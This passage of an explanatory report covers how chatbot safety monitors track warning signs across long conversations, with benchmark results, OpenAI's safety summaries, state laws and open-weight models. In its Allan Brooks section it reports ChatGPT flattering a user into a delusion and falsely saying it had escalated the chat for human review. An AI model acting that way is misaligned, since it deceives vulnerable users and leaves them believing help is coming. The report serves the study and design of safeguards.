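A monitor that only counted flags would also end up marking every heavy user as suspicious. The software flagged 14.9% of replies in DelusionEval and 1.5% in WildChat, the collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. At the WildChat rate, someone who received 1,000 harmless replies would get about 15 flags. The monitor therefore needs to take into account the share of replies flagged, and to treat long harmless stretches as evidence in the user's favour.

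Tests of these monitors can contain the same mistake. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that in CoSafe, a benchmark of 1,800 conversations, every unsafe conversation has three user messages and every safe conversation has one. A program could therefore get a perfect score by counting the messages and ignoring the words. In the paper's own benchmark, safe and unsafe conversations all have eight user messages.

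The result also depends on the starting probability. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users express suicidal intent in a given week, 15 times the rate in the example. At that rate, ten independent messages would raise the probability to 61% instead of 9%. A company therefore can't use one threshold for every kind of harm.

Safeguards also should not wait for a pattern when a message is alarming on its own, such as the explicit disclosures in Common Sense Media's tests of parental alerts.

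### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. In the company's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its own rules after many messages over a long period.

OpenAI did not explain the cause. One plausible reason is that a language model continues the text it is given, and after hundreds of agreeable replies the most likely continuation is another one. According to Longreads (2025), Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, described a related problem: chatbots can struggle to recognise that a long conversation has become absurd and to correct course.

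Scattering warning signs through a conversation can weaken a model's response to them, even if the conversation is fairly short. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) uses nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, written with three mental health support workers. In each scenario, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking pasta. The user also mentions five warning signs, such as poor sleep, loss of appetite and withdrawal from other people.

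The researchers ran each scenario in two versions, one with all five signs in the 21st message and the other with a single sign in every fifth message, ending with the 21st. The user's messages were otherwise identical. Two of the support workers had decided in advance how strongly the AI should respond, from gently suggesting help to putting the task aside.

| Model | Met the standard with all signs in one message | Met it with signs spread out |
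|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Despite its 3% figure, GPT-5.5 at least gently suggested support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers wanted a firmer response in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3 did worse by this measure, and it failed to acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of spread-out conversations, up from 1%.

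Peart and colleagues scored only the reply to the 21st message, so a model that had recommended a doctor at the 11th got no credit for it, which may exaggerate the gap. Claude models scored highest, and another Claude model did the grading, but its grades closely matched those of a researcher who graded 80 replies without knowing which version of the scenario they came from. The test also used the models without the classifiers, memory and system prompts of the finished products, so it shows how little some models can do unaided and why a separate monitor might help.

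Professionals sometimes make the same mistake. Peart and colleagues cite a Home Office analysis of domestic homicide reviews in Britain, which found cases where police had considered only the latest incident each time they assessed risk.

### The Allan Brooks conversation

The best-documented failure of this kind is the conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness. In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, puts its length at more than a million words and 300 hours over about three weeks, or about 14 hours a day. Software could detect such heavy use, which is a warning sign, without analysing the content of the messages.

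Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts from Brooks and ran classifiers on part of them. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed the classifiers to study emotional use of ChatGPT (Phang et al., 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*) and released them publicly in March, two months before the conversation. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025).

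How much those shares tell us depends on how often the classifiers flag ordinary conversations. If they found unwavering agreement in 40% of all ChatGPT messages, a flag would be only about twice as likely in the Brooks conversation as elsewhere. If they found it in 1%, a flag would be 85 times as likely. Anyone who wanted to use these classifiers as an alarm would first need to know the rate for ordinary conversations.

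Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Zeff wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI was running any such classifiers on ChatGPT at the time. The company had called the research a first step and had not committed to using the classifiers. OpenAI said in response to Adler's findings that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot handles distress.

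Once Brooks realised that he had been misled, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and a few hours later it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident" (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether other software has flagged a conversation. Such false claims are dangerous because a user who believes that staff are already dealing with the problem may stop looking for help. Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly.

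Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological effects and offering the transcripts. Support sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him, then a general message about chatbots making mistakes. A detailed complaint from the user is far stronger evidence than a classifier score and needs no statistics to interpret, but it helps only if support staff recognise it and pass it to the safety team.

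Brooks eventually broke free with help from a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which had not been part of the three weeks of agreement. One case proves little, but it fits Adler's advice that companies should encourage users to start new chats more often. In a new chat, the model's earlier replies no longer influence it, but the earlier warning signs are also lost unless the product carries them over.

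### Carrying warning signs into later conversations

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier messages that may matter in rare, high-risk situations (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and gives them to ChatGPT in a later conversation only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and ChatGPT is not meant to use them to personalise its replies.

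Suppose a user writes on Monday that he wants to hurt a colleague who got him fired. On Thursday, in a new chat, he asks when office car parks usually empty. That question seems harmless on its own, but if ChatGPT has a note of what he said on Monday, it can decline to answer and try to calm him down.

OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a single conversation, and tested both changes on difficult cases that imitated high-risk situations. The figures show how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply:

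| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI did not publish the baseline rates for these improvements. If the increases are relative, a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% safe replies, or from 60% to 91%. In the first case, ChatGPT would still fail most of the time. OpenAI also designed the tests, so they may resemble the cases it had in mind when training the model.

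Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because an average can hide serious errors. An average of 4.34 could mean that about two-thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest scored 5, or that about a sixth scored 1 and the rest scored 5.

OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about everyday use, but OpenAI did not report results for harmless users whose summaries were wrong. An outside researcher could test how such errors affect these users by adapting the method of Peart and colleagues to the ChatGPT app. The researcher would spread warning signs over several chats on some accounts, and make the same remarks with innocent explanations on others.

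Anthropic uses summaries to help it decide whether an account is being abused, rather than to change what the chatbot writes next, as OpenAI does. Anthropic's post on building safeguards for Claude describes hierarchical summarisation, in which software condenses individual interactions into short summaries and then analyses many summaries together to find problems with an account, such as an automated influence operation.

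Summaries also save a lot of computation. Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, tested a monitor that checks the whole preceding dialogue for unhealthy attachment at every turn. A conversation of 100 messages with 200 tokens each is 20,000 tokens long, but a monitor that reread everything after each message would process about a million tokens, unless it could reuse earlier calculations. With a 50-token summary of each conversation, a monitor could compare 100 such conversations by reading 5,000 tokens instead of two million. But a summary may leave out a detail that becomes important only later.

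### What a monitor can trigger

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) quotes Jared Moore as saying that chatbots lack ways to "tap the brakes" on a spiralling conversation or direct an unstable person to help. OpenAI has since announced several such measures.

The mildest response to warning signs is a more cautious answer. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would be more conservative about sharing information that could be misused if recent chats showed warning signs of violence. The company is working to apply the stricter limits to users it believes are under 18 even without such signs. A product can also pass the message to another model, as OpenAI does with some signs of distress.

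*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tests a more flexible version. A monitor reads the conversation after each user message and gives the chatbot written feedback to consider in its reply. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the monitor when to intervene, because intervening too aggressively leads to needless refusals.

Under the October plan, ChatGPT will also be able to take the firmer step of ending a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If it ends several chats for this reason, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The company has not defined the warning signs or published how many chats it has ended.

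Ending a chat stops the model from encouraging the user, but it also removes the chance to calm them down. The user can open a new chat immediately, so the measure depends on software that keeps a record of the previous one. The tradeoff is harder with suicidal users. Adam Raine's parents object that OpenAI's systems never stopped his conversations, but a person in crisis whose chat closes may be left with nobody to talk to. A product that ends such a chat should at least leave a hotline number on the screen, with an easy way to call someone.

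In August 2025 OpenAI was considering two ways to connect a ChatGPT user in crisis with a trusted contact. In one, the user sends a message or makes a call with a single click, with suggested wording provided. In the other, the user agrees in advance that ChatGPT may approach a chosen person in severe cases. OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* notes concerns about privacy and mistaken alerts in the version that OpenAI was developing by April 2026. The one-click version leaves the decision with the user, but someone in acute danger may never click. An automatic alert doesn't depend on the user clicking, but a false alarm cannot be undone once the contact has seen it.

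The monitor can also send the case to human reviewers, who are slower but can look for an innocent explanation before anyone outside the company hears about it. Only a tiny number of cases go on to the police.

The more harm a mistaken action does, the more certain the company should be before taking it. A simple rule is to act when the probability of danger exceeds:

cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

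Suppose failing to act on a real danger has a cost of 200. The other costs in this table are equally invented:

| Action | Cost if the user is harmless | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious answers | 1 | 0.5% |
| Ending the chat | 10 | 4.8% |
| Alerting a trusted contact | 100 | 33% |

A monitor that treated fifteen angry messages as independent would calculate a 77% probability that the user is dangerous and take all three actions. If one user in 100 has a harmless reason to write such messages, the true probability is about 1%, which justifies only the first action. Assuming independence could therefore lead the monitor to alert the families of about 100 harmless people for each dangerous one.

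### Privacy and mistaken labels

A safety summary records some of the most private things a person can tell a chatbot. Anyone who obtained it, through a data breach or a court order, would learn about a suicidal or violent thought without searching through months of conversation. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time but has not published how long. In its post, OpenAI also does not explain whether users can read or correct summaries about themselves.

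A wrong summary can distort every later conversation in which ChatGPT uses it. For example, a nurse might ask about fatal doses for her work, and the summary might leave out the reason. Suppose this raises her estimated risk from 0.01%, the same as an ordinary user's, to 1%. If she then asks an ambiguous question that is ten times as likely to come from someone at risk as from someone who isn't, her estimated risk rises to 9%, while an ordinary user's would rise to only 0.1%. She may then get vague answers about medicines and respond angrily, and the software may record her anger as another warning sign.

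Even a very accurate system would put many people in her position. On a service with 900 million users, one mistaken summary for every 10,000 users would affect 90,000 people. Some of them would receive cautious answers because of what a relative wrote on a shared account.

Companies can reduce this damage by having summaries record what the user wrote, such as "asked about fatal doses and mentioned a hospital shift", because the model can't reconsider the evidence later if all it has is a label such as "suicide risk". Software should also avoid treating the chatbot's own cautious replies, or an earlier summary, as new evidence. Making summaries expire automatically limits how long an error lasts, but it can also erase a real warning, since someone may plan an attack for months. Letting users see their summaries would help the nurse correct hers, but it would also show a dangerous user what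 to avoid writing.

Akpinar and colleagues go further and recommend encrypting the results of monitoring, restricting access to them and deleting them as soon as possible. They also warn against using flags to judge particular users or conversations. A company could follow that advice and still learn that a new model encourages dependence more than the old one did, then retrain it. But it could not warn the model about a particular user, which is the purpose of a safety summary. For delusion and dependence, fixing the model's behaviour for everyone may achieve much of the benefit with far less intrusion. When a user is planning violence, there is often nothing wrong with the model's replies, so a company that wants to intervene has to keep some information about the user.

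## Timing and coverage compared

A streaming classifier can within seconds stop a model from giving instructions for making a toxin, but it will probably miss that a user has become more desperate over three weeks. A reviewer who reads the whole history may notice that change, but would usually be too late to stop the instructions.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Evidence it uses | What it can do | Harms it suits | Main error |
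|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | Before the first token | The user's message | Block the request, add instructions or switch models | Openly dangerous requests | Misses innocent-looking requests that lead to harmful answers |
| Streaming classifier or probe | While the model writes | The prompt and the reply so far | Stop the reply | Dangerous instructions | Stops harmless replies on sensitive subjects |
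| Holding output back | Before the user sees a reply or a program runs a command | A block of text, a whole reply, an image or a command | Withhold it | Cruel remarks, images of real people, irreversible actions by agents | Delays harmless output, and still releases whatever the classifier misses |
| Steering | Before the reply or at each token | The conversation or the model's activations | Change the reply without ending it | Distress, borderline questions | Makes a good answer worse without the user knowing |
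| Conversation-level monitoring | After several messages | Many messages, sometimes from several conversations | Make answers more cautious, end the chat, alert a contact or call in a reviewer | Delusion, dependence, plans that develop slowly | Counts related messages as independent evidence |
| Human review | After a flag reaches a reviewer | The conversation, the account and sometimes outside evidence | Dismiss the flag, ban the user or contact the police | Planned violence, influence operations, appeals | Comes too late, or never happens |

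Safeguards lower in the table generally have more evidence but less time to act. A company can't get both more evidence and more time from one safeguard, because the evidence that would make a judgement more reliable is often in messages the user has not sent yet.

### A simple model of harm prevented

A rough calculation can combine timing with coverage:

share of harm prevented = coverage × recall × share of detections that arrive in time

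Coverage here is the share of harmful use to which the safeguard applies. A detection arrives in time if the company can still act before the harm occurs. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Harm | Safeguard | Coverage | Recall | In time | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions that are usable at once | Streaming classifier | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 71% |
| Dangerous instructions that are usable at once | Human review | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4% |
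| A crisis that builds over weeks | Classifier that checks single messages | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 18% |
| A crisis that builds over weeks | Human review of conversation-level flags | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 38% |

For dangerous instructions, human review has higher recall but prevents far less harm, because the user has usually copied the answer before a reviewer sees the flagged answer. In the slow crisis, the single-message classifier always acts in time when it detects something, but most messages contain nothing it can detect. Reviewing the whole conversation takes longer but prevents about twice as much harm.

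Because the three factors are multiplied, a company gains most by improving the weakest one. For human review of dangerous instructions, perfect recall would raise the harm prevented only from 4% to 4.5%, while doubling the share of reviews that arrive in time would raise it to 8%. For the single-message classifier in the slow crisis, extra speed would prevent no more harm, but doubling recall would raise the harm prevented from 18% to 36%.

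Using both safeguards helps more in the slow crisis than with dangerous instructions. If they cover the same 90% of use and their failures are independent, together they prevent 48% of the harm in the slow crisis, compared with 38% for human review alone. For dangerous instructions, adding human review raises the share prevented only from 71% to 72%. The real gains would probably be smaller, since a vague message that one safeguard misses is more likely to get past the other too.

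The model assumes that every timely detection prevents the harm. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI detected the danger months before the shooting, but its response did not prevent it. If only half of timely detections led to an effective response, the 38% in the table would fall to 19%.

It also ignores false positives. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 1,000 of whom are heading towards a crisis, and human review of conversation-level flags prevents 378 of those crises. If the company also wrongly alerts the families of 0.1% of the roughly 9 million other users it covers, it sends about 9,000 false alarms, or 24 for each crisis prevented. A company that looked only at harm prevented would always choose the lowest threshold for flagging.

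Bans can make human review more useful than you would expect from the 4%. If someone needs ten answers for a project and a reviewer closes the account after the fourth, that person can't get the other six without opening another account. The prospect of a ban may also deter people from asking, but this is hard to measure because someone who decides not to ask leaves no conversation to count.

### Developer access and products built by other companies

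The 90% coverage in the examples is too high for some products. In ChatGPT, OpenAI controls the model, the app and the user's account. When a developer builds a product on the same model, the developer controls the app and the accounts, and decides which extra safeguards to add. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service, but they can choose whether to use it or build their own filter.

Filters for weapons and cyberattacks are easier to extend to these products because the provider can run them on its own servers. Safeguards for people in crisis depend much more on the app. Parental alerts and trusted contacts are features of ChatGPT, so a teenager who confides in another company's chatbot gets something similar only if that company builds it.

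Monitoring across conversations is also harder when people use a model through a developer's product. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI suggests that the developer send an identifier for the session instead of the person, so someone who comes back the next day may look like a new user. Identifiers also do not carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so a developer has to send the same one to each.

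A user's complaint can reveal what the classifiers missed, but it may not reach the company that made the model. In 2024, the Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* reviewed the policies of six large AI developers. It gave the example of My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Users could report a bad reply to Snapchat in the app, but to tell OpenAI they had to find a form on its website. OpenAI did not require companies to pass on such reports.

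The review also found that all six developers offered content filters but generally let customers leave them off. Microsoft was the exception. To weaken or turn off certain safety features on its Azure service, customers had to apply and have one of seven permitted uses. The Center for American Progress recommended that filters be compulsory and on by default. Some of these policies may have changed since 2024.

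Companies that run their own chatbots also differ. For *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), Aaronson and Moreno searched four companies' websites in December 2025 for a self-harm policy. They found one for Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek but not for xAI, and none of the four named anyone accountable for responsible AI. A published policy lets outsiders know what the company is trying to do, but it is weak evidence of protection, since OpenAI's did not prevent the failures in Common Sense Media's tests.

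### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

Some business customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may want a provider to delete their text as soon as the model has replied. A streaming classifier can still work as usual, because it needs the text only while the model is writing. But reviewers can't read a conversation after the provider deletes it, and a monitor can't compare new messages with earlier ones.

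The provider could keep a count of flags without keeping the text. If an account produced 40 flags for violence in a week, the count would show that something was wrong, but a reviewer could not tell whether the account belonged to a crime novelist or someone planning an attack. The provider would have to ask the customer, who may have kept the text, or decide from the count alone.

In the model of harm prevented, deleting the text would leave the streaming classifier's figure at 71% but cut the figure for human review of a slow crisis from 38% to almost nothing. That loss may be acceptable in software that sorts invoices, but it is much more serious in a companion app, where slow harms are the main concern.

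### Languages other than English

A classifier can have lower recall in some languages because it may have been trained on fewer examples in them. Suppose 60% of harmful conversations are in English, where a classifier catches 80% of them, and 40% are in other languages, where it catches 50%. Its overall recall is 68%. Users who write in less common languages could have much weaker protection than readers would expect from the published average.

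Translated training examples, which Anthropic used for its first Constitutional Classifiers, can reduce this gap. But translation may miss slang, local names for drugs or the indirect ways people talk about suicide. It can also cause false positives if a harmless idiom sounds violent when translated literally.

Human review can also be weaker in some languages. Whether "He'll regret it on Friday" is a threat depends on tone, which machine translation may lose, and a small team is unlikely to include fluent readers of every language its users write in. If the few reviewers who read a language are asleep or have a long queue, flags in that language wait longer. Both recall and the share of detections that arrive in time can therefore be lower in some languages. To find these gaps, a company would need to measure recall, false positives and waiting times separately for each language.

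### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and run it without the developer's filters or reviewers. But the developer can try to leave out a dangerous ability before release.

The Chinese company Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. Moonshot then compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

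| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so Moonshot gave the public a much better hacking tool than before, though a less capable one than it could have released.

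The limited effect is understandable. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a large amount of further training, so it probably retained anything K3 had learned about hacking. Exploiting a flaw also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Removing enough training material to make a model poor at hacking might also make it poor at finding and fixing flaws.

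Removing material from training has one advantage over a filter, because users have no separate program to switch off. To restore the missing ability, they have to train the model further, which takes suitable examples, skill and computing power. That may stop a casual user, but probably not a well-funded group.

One company's restraint also achieves less when other companies do not follow it. On Moonshot's test, an attacker could do better by downloading DeepSeek's model than by using Kimi. Cutting Kimi's capabilities further would have made DeepSeek's model more attractive to attackers, who could still have downloaded it.

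Open-weight models also limit how long filters on closed models can keep a dangerous ability out of reach. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Even perfect filters on a closed model might therefore delay an attacker by only about half a year, though defenders can use that time to fix flaws.

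Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the institute's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A company can fix a weakness in a hosted filter the same day it finds it, but releasing a corrected open-weight model doesn't change the copies already in use.

Coverage has to mean the share of harmful use, not of all use, because people who expect a filter to stop them have the strongest reason to switch to these models. Suppose 95% of all chatbot conversations take place on services with filters, but half of the people seeking help with cyberattacks run open-weight models. Coverage for that harm is then 50%, and the streaming classifier in the model prevents 40% of it instead of 71%.

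### What US state laws require

Many of the safeguards described so far are voluntary, but several US states now require chatbot providers to protect people at risk of suicide. California's main law on this, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service or certain other business purposes.

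The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so a chatbot can meet it without being designed for companionship. In the legal guide *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots.

Under SB 243, a companion chatbot may not talk to users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The operator must also refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts during a conversation, so a weekly review of stored chats would be too slow. The law does not prescribe a method, but the law firm ZwillGen suggests that operators may need to monitor prompts and replies in real time to comply.

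A referral alone can be a weak measure. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 laws require operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, but only Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require them to do more when the signs are severe or keep returning. Oregon's law covers users who continue to express suicidal thoughts after the chatbot gives them crisis resources. To comply, an operator must track earlier messages, so the duty is close to conversation-level monitoring.

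California added much more detailed rules for children in September 2026 with a second law, Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Operators must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An app will normally receive the user's age group from the phone's operating system, so it doesn't need a classifier to guess age from the conversation. Eichen and Leong note that websites may not receive this signal and will need another method, such as estimating age from a photo of the user's face.

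The table shows when the main duties apply. Those from Adam's Law are for operators that allow children to use their chatbots.

| Point in the process | Duty | Law | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot talks to users | Have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and publish its details | SB 243 | January 2026 |
| Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot | Assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them | Adam's Law | July 2027 |
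| During a conversation | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | SB 243 | January 2026 |
| During a conversation, if a child is in imminent danger | Alert a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis helpline | Adam's Law | July 2027 |
| Across conversations | Limit children by default to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and restrict the chatbot's memory | Adam's Law | July 2027 |
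| After serious self-harm or a death linked to the chatbot | Notify a parent if practicable, and keep relevant conversations for at least three years | Adam's Law | July 2027 |
| Every year | Report the number of crisis referrals to the state | SB 243 | July 2027 |
| Every two years | Have an independent auditor check compliance | Adam's Law | First audit by January 2029 |

An operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide does not have to tell the child's parents. It can comply by giving the child a button that calls a helpline instead. If it chooses to alert the parents, it must do so "as soon as practicable", which sets no limit in minutes or hours. The helpline option protects a child whose parents are part of the danger, but it depends on the child pressing the button.

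The memory rule has an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, so OpenAI's safety summaries could probably continue even when ordinary memory is off. The time limits may also reduce the risk that safeguards weaken in very long conversations, although a child can still return to the same subject every day.

SB 243 requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Adam's Law deletes that duty when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its own protections don't start until 1 July. The wording of the two laws suggests that California will require no such reminders during those six months.

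Other states are following. New York passed a law in October 2026 that bars chatbots from pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm when they talk to minors, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law takes effect in January 2027 and applies to the chatbot's design, so a company can't comply just by reviewing harmful conversations afterwards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

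The California laws leave much of the later response to the companies. Neither requires a person to read flagged conversations or sets a threshold for contacting the police. The laws focus on suicide, self-harm and risks to children, so an adult who uses a chatbot to plan an attack would mostly fall outside them. Tobey and colleagues point out that some other states' protocols cover violence towards other people.

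The laws cover products built on another company's model, because the operator is whoever makes the chatbot available to users in California. A small firm that rents a model for a companion app cannot leave the crisis protocol to the model's developer. From July 2027, operators that admit children will also need a public way for people to report incidents to them, but Adam's Law does not require them to forward those reports to the developer. Someone who runs an open-weight model alone at home has no separate operator to carry out these duties.

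SB 243's annual reports will give the public some new figures, but the number of referrals is hard to interpret. A company with 50,000 referrals may have more users in distress than one with 5,000, or it may be better at detecting them. The count also doesn't show how many users needed a referral and never received one. The audits under Adam's Law could be more informative because they have to describe how the operator tested its safeguards. But the public will get only a high-level summary, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.
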